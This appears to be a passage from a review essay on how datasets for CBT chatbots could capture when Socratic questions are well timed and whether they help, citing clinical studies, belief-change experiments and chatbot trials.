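The session described at the start took 11 turns to get from the client's original thought to "I don't know I'll be fired, only that I haven't had an answer," which is a natural place to stop testing the thought. Lee, Kim and colleagues kept only dialogues of 20 to 35 turns, so they would have discarded this session as too short. They reasonably wanted dialogues closer in length to real counselling, but as a result CACTUS has no example of a conversation that ends early because the client has what they need.

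Zhou and colleagues treat longer conversations and more questions as strengths. In their tests, the chatbot trained on DiaCBT averaged 12.1 exchanges and 9.0 questions per conversation, while CAMEL averaged 9.4 exchanges and 7.7 questions. The DiaCBT chatbot asked more questions because its conversations were longer. Per exchange, it asked slightly fewer than CAMEL (0.75 against 0.81), which may well be an advantage, since it leaves more room for reflection.

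We can learn even less about stopping from the simulated sessions in *Move by Move*. Baldo and colleagues told the simulated client to send at least 40 messages, cover at least four topics and refuse any attempt to finish early. They also told the therapist not to end the conversation. These rules gave them enough turns to count, but neither speaker was free to decide when to stop.

*CCD-CBT* does have a rule for when to stop. After discussing an alternative thought, the therapist asks how strongly the client believes it. If the answer is below 90%, the control agent moves on to a behavioural experiment, in which the client tests the idea in everyday life. The client with the unanswered email might ask a colleague how long the manager usually takes to reply. This is better than arguing until the client agrees, although the threshold is arbitrary. In the example about a cold, the client gives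 no number and says only that the alternative may be true but rest is still hard. The control agent moves on to an experiment anyway, which seems sensible.

### Records that could teach timing

To teach timing, a record has to include every turn before the question. The last few turns alone would reveal whether the therapist had just asked the same question, but not whether the client had answered it 40 turns ago. The record should also identify the thought the therapist is testing.

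The conversation alone may not be enough, because a model can still learn mostly from a question's wording. One remedy is to use the same question as a good example after one conversation and a bad example after another. For the evidence question at the start of this section, the preference pairs might be:

| Conversation so far | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The client has explained the fear, but nobody has examined it | "What supports that idea, and what goes against it?" | "What happened?" |
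| The client has just arrived and explained nothing | "What happened?" | "What supports that idea, and what goes against it?" |

A model that ignored the conversation would get only half of these pairs right. Clinicians could create such pairs from existing transcripts by marking points where a particular question would be too early or unnecessary. The clinicians should see only the turns up to that point, since a therapist in the room wouldn't know what the client was about to say. Several clinicians should judge each point, because there is often more than one good next step.

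To capture sequence, the record should link each question to the earlier answer that prompted it. If the client mentions two missed deadlines and the therapist asks about them, the link shows that the therapist changed course because of the answer. Generated dialogues could include such links too, but only if the model playing the therapist can't see the client's answers in advance and isn't following a fixed plan.

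To learn when to stop asking questions, a chatbot needs examples of therapists stopping, which datasets that extract only questions leave out. A useful record would include the summary after the last question about a thought and the reason the therapist stopped there, such as the client reaching a conclusion, the client getting tired, or something more urgent coming up. Cases where the client still believes the thought are especially important, because a chatbot trained only on successful endings may keep asking until the client gives in.

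Developers could check a dataset like this by repeating Ang and colleagues' test with question timing instead of question type. One model would predict whether a question is well timed from the question alone, and another would also use the conversation. If both did about equally well, models would still be learning mostly wording from the dataset.

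## Outcome labels: did the question help?

An outcome label records what changed in the client after a question or a session. A dataset needs these labels to show whether a question helped, because a question can be appropriate and still leave the client as frightened as before. Many of the collections described so far rely instead on quality scores, which measure how good a judge thinks a question is.

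### Four kinds of outcome label

Suppose the therapist has just asked the client with the unanswered email, "How long does your manager usually take to answer you?" A researcher could look for its effect in four places:

| Outcome label | Example | Cost | Link to one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's next reply | "Often two days" | Very low, since the transcript already contains it, but someone has to interpret it | Close |
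| Belief in the thought, before and after | 76 out of 100, then 60 | A few seconds per rating, and an interruption | Close if the ratings come just before and just after the question |
| Symptom change by the next session | A depression score 2 points lower | A questionnaire every week | Weak, since it covers a whole session and the days after it |
| Symptoms at the end of treatment | No longer depressed after 16 weeks | Months of follow-up, and some clients drop out | Almost none |

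The client's next reply is the label that takes the least effort to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread. A client may say "I suppose so" to be polite. "I did miss two deadlines" looks like a setback but may be a very useful admission. A belief rating is clearer because the client supplies the number, but the belief can weaken for an hour and then return. Clients presumably care most about the last two outcomes, which are the hardest to trace to any particular question.

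### Symptoms by the next session

The best-known clinical study used the third label. Justin Braun and colleagues at Ohio State University followed 55 adults with depression through a 16-week course of cognitive therapy. According to PsyPost's *Socratic questioning* (2015), which carries the university's account, patients filled in a symptom questionnaire at the start of each session. Researchers watched videos of each patient's first three sessions and estimated how often the therapist used Socratic questioning.

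The main analysis compared each patient's sessions with one another. If a patient's three sessions were rated 2, 3 and 4, they would count as −1, 0 and +1 relative to that patient's average. This removes stable differences between patients, so the result isn't distorted if, for example, talkative patients have therapists who always ask many questions.

*Socratic questioning improves depressive symptoms regardless of therapeutic relationship* (Oldt, 2015) reports that when a session's rating was one standard deviation higher, the patient's score on the Beck Depression Inventory was 1.51 points lower at the next session. This is a small change on a scale of 0 to 63, though a worthwhile one for a single week. Multiplying it by 16 weeks would be a mistake, because the ratings covered only the first three sessions. The link remained when the researchers controlled for the therapeutic alliance,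 meaning how well patient and therapist get on and agree about the work.

It is less clear what the raters counted as Socratic. In one of PsyPost's sample questions, the therapist asks a divorced patient for evidence of having succeeded, and so of not being a total failure, but not for evidence on the other side. If the raters counted many such questions as Socratic, the result applies to a looser kind of questioning than Padesky's.

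*Cognitive Bias and Medication Use Moderate the Relation of Socratic Questioning* (Vittorio, Braun and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the link between Socratic questioning and improvement varied with four characteristics that clients had before treatment. The sample was also 55 depressed adults with ratings of sessions 1 to 3, apparently the same people, so the study is not an independent replication. Personality disorders and dysfunctional attitudes made no clear difference. Socratic questioning predicted improvement more strongly in clients who were too pessimistic about future events in their lives, and in clients who were not taking antidepressants.

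The finding about pessimism makes sense, because a client who is certain of being fired over one unanswered email has made a prediction that questions can test. But both effects were small, and with four characteristics tested in 55 people, either could be due to chance.

Vittorio and colleagues also compared clients with one another. Among clients not on medication, those whose therapists questioned more tended to improve more (p = 0.046). Among clients on medication, the association was negative but not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Pooling all clients in a dataset could therefore hide a benefit for some of them.

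In a later study, *Using Socratic Questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction*, Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues (2022) reported evidence that cognitive change is a mediator, meaning that questions change what clients think and this change then eases their depression. If that is right, a belief rating is a sensible early label, because it measures a step between the question and symptom relief.

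Stone and Strunk (2019), in *Fostering Cognitive Change in Cognitive Therapy of Depression*, studied the first half of that path. They chose 62 patients who had reported much more cognitive change in one session than in an adjacent session, and compared the two sessions. Both the alliance and the therapist's use of cognitive methods were related to the change, but when several factors were analyzed together, only cognitive methods remained significant. However, these methods include more than Socratic questions, and the patients rated their own cognitive change.

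Evidence from other treatments is more scattered. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy to adapt cognitive processing therapy (CPT MOST)*, a trial protocol for a trauma therapy, describes therapists' skill in Socratic questioning as highly predictive of improvement. Braun's raters estimated frequency rather than skill, and a chatbot could easily ask more questions without improving them. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a systematic review, found eight studies that related therapists' statements of all kinds to symptoms, with some positive correlations and some negative.

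No data exist yet for the fourth label. The 2023 review *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* found no research on whether Socratic questioning is related to improvement at the end of psychotherapy. Daniel Strunk, who worked on the Ohio State studies, suspects that cognitive therapy has lasting effects partly because patients learn to question their own thoughts. His explanation is plausible, but weekly scores from the first month of treatment can't show whether it is right.

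### Therapists may question more when clients are ready

All of these clinical studies observed what therapists chose to do, and therapists respond to their clients. Consider two weeks with the client who fears being fired:

- In the first week, the client has slept badly and cries for much of the session. The therapist mostly listens and asks five Socratic questions. A week later, the client's depression score is unchanged.
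- In the second week, the client arrives calmer, having heard that a colleague also waits days for replies. The therapist asks twenty Socratic questions. A week later, the score is 5 points lower.

A session with more questions can precede a bigger improvement even if the questions did nothing, because the client was already recovering. Comparing sessions within one client accounts for stable differences between clients, but not for changes from week to week. Controlling for the therapeutic alliance accounts for one of those changes, but not for sleep, good news or readiness to examine a thought.

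The bias can also run the other way. Some therapists probably ask more questions when a client is stuck, which would make useful questions look ineffective. Nobody can tell from the 1.51 points which bias was more common.

Another approach is to identify when a client improved and then look for what led to it. Some depressed clients have "sudden gains", large improvements between one session and the next. Lemmens, DeRubeis and colleagues (2021) note in *Therapy Processes Associated With Sudden Gains in Cognitive Therapy for Depression* that few researchers have tried to identify what leads to these gains. They used ratings of 36 video recordings to examine the sessions around them. This narrows the search from a whole treatment to one session. But a client who is about to improve may already be easier to question in that session.

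### Success within a debate

Judging passages instead of sessions ties outcomes more closely to individual questions. In *What works in the Socratic debate?*, Pardo-Cebrián and colleagues analysed 113 passages of Socratic questioning from 18 clinical cases, using the Spanish coding system described earlier. They looked at sequences, such as what a therapist said just before a question and how the client then responded.

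Questions directed the client's response more effectively when the therapist had said certain things first. In the successful debates, therapists also often used an "aversive component" in response to particular things the client said. Disapproval is an obvious example in this kind of coding. If the client says, "They're going to fire me," the therapist might answer, "There you go again, predicting the future," and then ask for evidence.

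Whether a question helped the client depends on how one defines success. A client can say what the therapist hoped to hear without believing it. For example, the client might say "they're probably just busy" to stop the therapist's disapproval, and still lie awake that night. Belief ratings at the end of the dialogue and a few days later would help distinguish a change in belief from mere agreement.

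The 113 passages also come from only 18 cases, so a few persuasive therapists or agreeable clients could account for much of the pattern. And the therapists chose when to be confrontational, so they may have confronted only clients who could tolerate it.

### Experiments on belief

Random assignment deals with the problem of readiness, because chance decides who gets which questions. Clark and Egan reviewed the literature in 2015 and found no direct evidence that the Socratic method benefits CBT. *Evaluating the role and proposed benefits of the Socratic Method in CBT*, a conference paper by Clark, Egan and colleagues from the same year, lists five benefits that therapists assume the method has: less distress and belief in unhelpful thoughts, better skills for re-evaluating them, more memorable and convincing conclusions, less resistance, and better outcomes overall. It reports two online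 experiments that tested the first and third by comparing a Socratic exercise with simply giving people information. The results supported the claim about memorable and convincing conclusions, but the Socratic exercise was not clearly better at changing beliefs.

Harrison, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of information presentation style on belief change*, ran a similar comparison with 69 people, using a common irrational belief. Each participant spent 15 minutes doing a Socratic exercise, reading an explanation or reading something irrelevant. The Socratic exercise changed belief more than the irrelevant reading did. The explanation's effect didn't differ significantly from that of either other activity.

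The direct comparison between questions and explanations showed no clear difference, so the study doesn't establish that questions work better. With about 23 people per group, it could have missed a moderate difference.

Belief also changed significantly in the group that read something irrelevant. People may rate a belief differently the second time because they have had time to think, or because they guess what the researchers want. A drop in belief from 80 to 70 after a question therefore doesn't show that the question caused it.

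People seem to like Socratic questioning. Heiniger, Clark and Egan (2018), in *Perceptions of Socratic and non-Socratic presentation of information in cognitive behaviour therapy*, showed 144 members of the public two videos of acted therapy. Viewers rated the Socratic therapist's questions as more helpful and more respectful of the client's autonomy, and said they would be more likely to take part in that therapist's tasks. But no one in the study had a belief tested, so the ratings are closer to a preference label than to an outcome label.

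The largest of these experiments is the one by Liu and colleagues, whose before-and-after belief ratings came up at the start. Its 389 participants rated their negative feelings in the same way. One group read neutral information, one read sympathy, one read a Socratic challenge, and one read sympathy followed by a challenge. Afterwards, they also rated how pushy, preachy or disrespectful the text seemed:

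| Feedback | Change in belief | Change in negative feelings | Pushiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | −0.29 | −0.25 | 3.00 |
| Sympathy | −0.58 | −0.74 | 2.67 |
| Socratic challenge | −0.77 | −0.51 | 3.41 |
| Sympathy, then challenge | −1.00 | −0.83 | 2.84 |

After adjustment for initial ratings and other differences, the Socratic challenge lowered belief by 0.49 points more than neutral information did. That is about two-thirds of a standard deviation of the initial ratings, a sizeable effect for one short text. Sympathy followed by a challenge lowered belief by 0.73 points more than neutral information did.

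The Socratic challenge ranks above sympathy when the outcome label is belief, but below it when the label is feelings. A chatbot trained only on the belief label would learn a different style from one trained only on the feelings label.

Liu and colleagues also asked participants to write a more balanced thought, which two coders scored from 0 to 3 without knowing which text the participant had read. "My friend may just be busy" would earn a 2, because it offers another explanation with little evidence. A 3 required separating facts from inferences, giving an alternative and reaching a balanced conclusion. The Socratic group averaged 2.02, compared with 1.80 for sympathy and 2.34 for the combined text. It is harder for participants to score well on this label by just agreeing with the text, and the label would suit therapy transcripts.

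The results apply to an easy case, though. About 80% of participants were aged 18 to 25, the setbacks were imaginary, and the second rating came right after the text. The experiment didn't test putting the challenge first, so it shows that combining sympathy with a challenge works well, but not that sympathy has to come first.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

*Response Generation for Cognitive Behavioral Therapy with Large Language Models* (Izumi, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024), an older Japanese study, tested questions in live conversations. People recruited online discussed a real worry with one of five chatbots. Every chatbot first asked about the situation, the mood and the automatic thought. One then asked six scripted questions: what supports the thought, what contradicts it, what other perspectives exist, and what the worst, best and most realistic outcomes would be. Two others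 used replies from language models instead, and the last two combined those replies with the script.

Participants rated the intensity of their bad mood from 0 to 100 at the start and the end. The researchers calculated

mood change = (initial score − final score) / initial score

so a drop from 80 to 40 counts as 0.5. The 86 valid conversations gave these averages:

| Chatbot | People | Mood change | Self-rated cognitive change |
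|---|---|---|---|
| Script only | 24 | 0.28 | 16.6 |
| Small counselling model | 14 | 0.22 | 14.4 |
| Small counselling model and script | 13 | 0.19 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4 | 17 | 0.44 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4 and script | 18 | 0.49 | 18.8 |

The average change would lower a mood rating of 80 to about 58 with the script and 45 with GPT-4. The difference in mood change was significant, but the difference in cognitive change was not.

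Both the script and GPT-4 asked questions, so the study did not compare asking questions with not asking them. An annotator found Socratic questions in every GPT-4 conversation, including those where the instructions told the model to leave the questions to the script. GPT-4 could adapt its questions to the user's answers, and it also offered reframes. In one example, it suggested that a user with acne try thinking, "I have control over my skin condition." The improvement could come from the adapted questions, the reframes or the warmer tone. Reply speed also differed. The script answered instantly, which some users took as a sign that nobody had considered what they wrote.

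The small counselling model's result matters to dataset builders because it shows that training on what real counsellors wrote doesn't guarantee better outcomes. Its developers had fine-tuned it on 29,062 pairs of context and reply from real counselling by text message, and it did no better than six fixed questions. The model was tiny even then, and GPT-4 is long out of date, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

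*AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0* (Held, Pridgen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the chatbot whose study protocol came up at the start. Sixty-one adults had free access to it for four weeks and used it 6.7 times on average, with about ten exchanges per conversation. Symptom scores fell modestly, with a Cohen's *d* (the drop in standard deviations) of 0.30 for depression, 0.25 for social anxiety, 0.33 for obsessive-compulsive symptoms and 0.28 for post-traumatic stress.

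There was no comparison group, so some or all of the improvement might have happened anyway. Participants also started with mild symptoms (an average depression score of 4.02 out of 12), which left limited room to improve. In another trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a structured, solution-focused AI therapy lowered depression scores by 2.7 points and ordinary ChatGPT lowered them by 2.5. That small difference is a reason for caution about crediting a particular style of conversation.

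For dataset builders, the design of Socrates 2.0 is more interesting than its symptom scores. One AI talks to the user, a second suggests improvements, and a third estimates how the user's belief is changing. Storing those estimates with each question would give every exchange a rough outcome label. But the estimates are guesses based on the user's words and would need to be checked against users' own ratings.

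Several users complained that the chatbot was repetitive, and one said "it kept asking me questions on my questions." Symptom questionnaires don't measure this, but a record of where people stopped replying would help show when questioning had gone on too long.

Outside therapy, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 400 people to test whether an AI-led Socratic conversation can increase intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. The conversation combines personalised Socratic reflection with step-by-step teaching about intellectual humility, so an effect of the whole conversation could not be credited to the questions alone.

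### Thirty questions and one score

Suppose a therapist asks thirty questions in a session, and the client's depression score is 6 points lower a week later. The change is the sum of whatever each question did and everything else that happened:

−6 = effect of question 1 + … + effect of question 30 + effect of everything else

This is one equation with 31 unknowns, so different explanations fit the same record. Each question might have lowered the score by 0.2 points, or one question might have lowered it by 10 while a few leading questions raised it by 4. The manager might also have approved the leave on the way home, which would explain the whole drop.

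Giving every question in a session the same good label would count "Isn't your manager probably just busy?" as much as the question about reply times. Scoring the therapist's skill as well would not show which question helped. Padesky's *Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale Manual* (2023) is meant to let researchers test whether competence is related to outcomes, but that test would evaluate therapists' sessions rather than their individual questions.

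More sessions would help in principle. A rule of thumb for the number needed in each of two groups, with and without a certain question, is

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If weekly depression scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and the question changes them by 0.2 points on average, each group needs 16 × (6/0.2)² = 14,400 sessions. A belief rating from 0 to 100, taken right after the question, might realistically show a difference of 5 points with a standard deviation of 15, in which case each group needs 16 × (15/5)² = 144 cases. These inputs are guesses, but most reasonable alternatives would still leave a large gap between the two sample sizes. More data would not remove the bias that arises because therapists choose when to ask the question.

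A question's effect also depends on what the client has already said, a difficulty that no sample size solves. The question about reply times helped because the client had already said that they sent the email only yesterday. If neither fact would have weakened the thought alone, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the questions that brought them up.

### Recording belief alongside each question

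SocratiQ draws on r/changemyview, where people can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, but its records don't include these awards. With them, researchers could have compared questions in comments that changed someone's mind with questions in comments that didn't. Deltas would still be an imprecise label for belief change, because each one goes to a whole comment, which often contains several arguments. A missing delta may also just mean the poster had stopped reading.

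Ratings can follow questions much more closely, as they did in one brain-imaging experiment. In *Transient contribution of left posterior parietal cortex to cognitive restructuring*, Sutoh, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2015) asked 22 healthy men about the belief that they should wash their hands after using the toilet. Inside the scanner, the men rated this belief from 0 to 100 before the first question and after each of the 24 questions, making 25 ratings in about 15 minutes. Three questions were repeated in rotation: why they should wash their hands, whether they really should, and why they might not have to.

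Belief tended to fall slightly as the questions continued (a correlation of −0.13). The first of the three questions lowered it most clearly, even though it asked for reasons in favour of the belief. A type label alone would not have predicted this effect. Perhaps the reasons seemed weaker once the men tried to list them.

The researchers' summary measure was less suited to judging questions. They subtracted each man's lowest rating from his highest, which gave an average difference of 31.5 points. A man whose belief rose from 61 to 88 would get the same score as one whose belief fell from 88 to 61, so a dataset should keep the individual ratings in the order they were given.

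For the session about the unanswered email, such a record might look like this, with invented ratings and a starting belief of 80:

| Therapist's question | Client's reply | Belief afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When did you send the email?" | Yesterday at four | 80 | 0 |
| "What makes losing the job seem likely?" | The company let two colleagues go | 88 | +8 |
| "Is there anything that doesn't fit?" | The manager has just assigned the stock count | 76 | −12 |
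| "How long does your manager usually take to answer you?" | Often two days | 60 | −16 |
| "How does all of this fit with your original thought?" | "I only know I haven't had an answer" | 45 | −15 |

The second question raised the client's belief, but it was still a reasonable question because a sound conclusion has to include the evidence for the fear. A chatbot rewarded for every immediate drop in belief would learn to avoid such questions and ask only for evidence against the fear. It would be safer to reward the change over the whole passage and use the individual ratings to see how it came about.

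Few clients would tolerate giving a rating after every question. A chatbot could instead ask for a rating before it starts testing a thought, another at the end, and one or two at random points in between. Across many conversations, the ratings at random points would follow every kind of question.

To separate a question's effect from the client's readiness, the chatbot could also choose at random between two next steps that a clinician considers equally acceptable. For instance, after the stock count comes up, it might either ask about reply times or summarise. The record would need to include both options and the probability of each. If belief then fell further on average after the question than after the summary, the difference would be due to the choice of step.

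The record should also include the client's belief and symptoms a week later, and whether the manager replied or the client lost the job. Lower belief isn't always better. For example, talking people out of washing their hands after using the toilet wouldn't help them. If the company was about to fire the client, a drop from 80 to 45 made the client's belief less accurate, and a question about how they would cope might have helped more.
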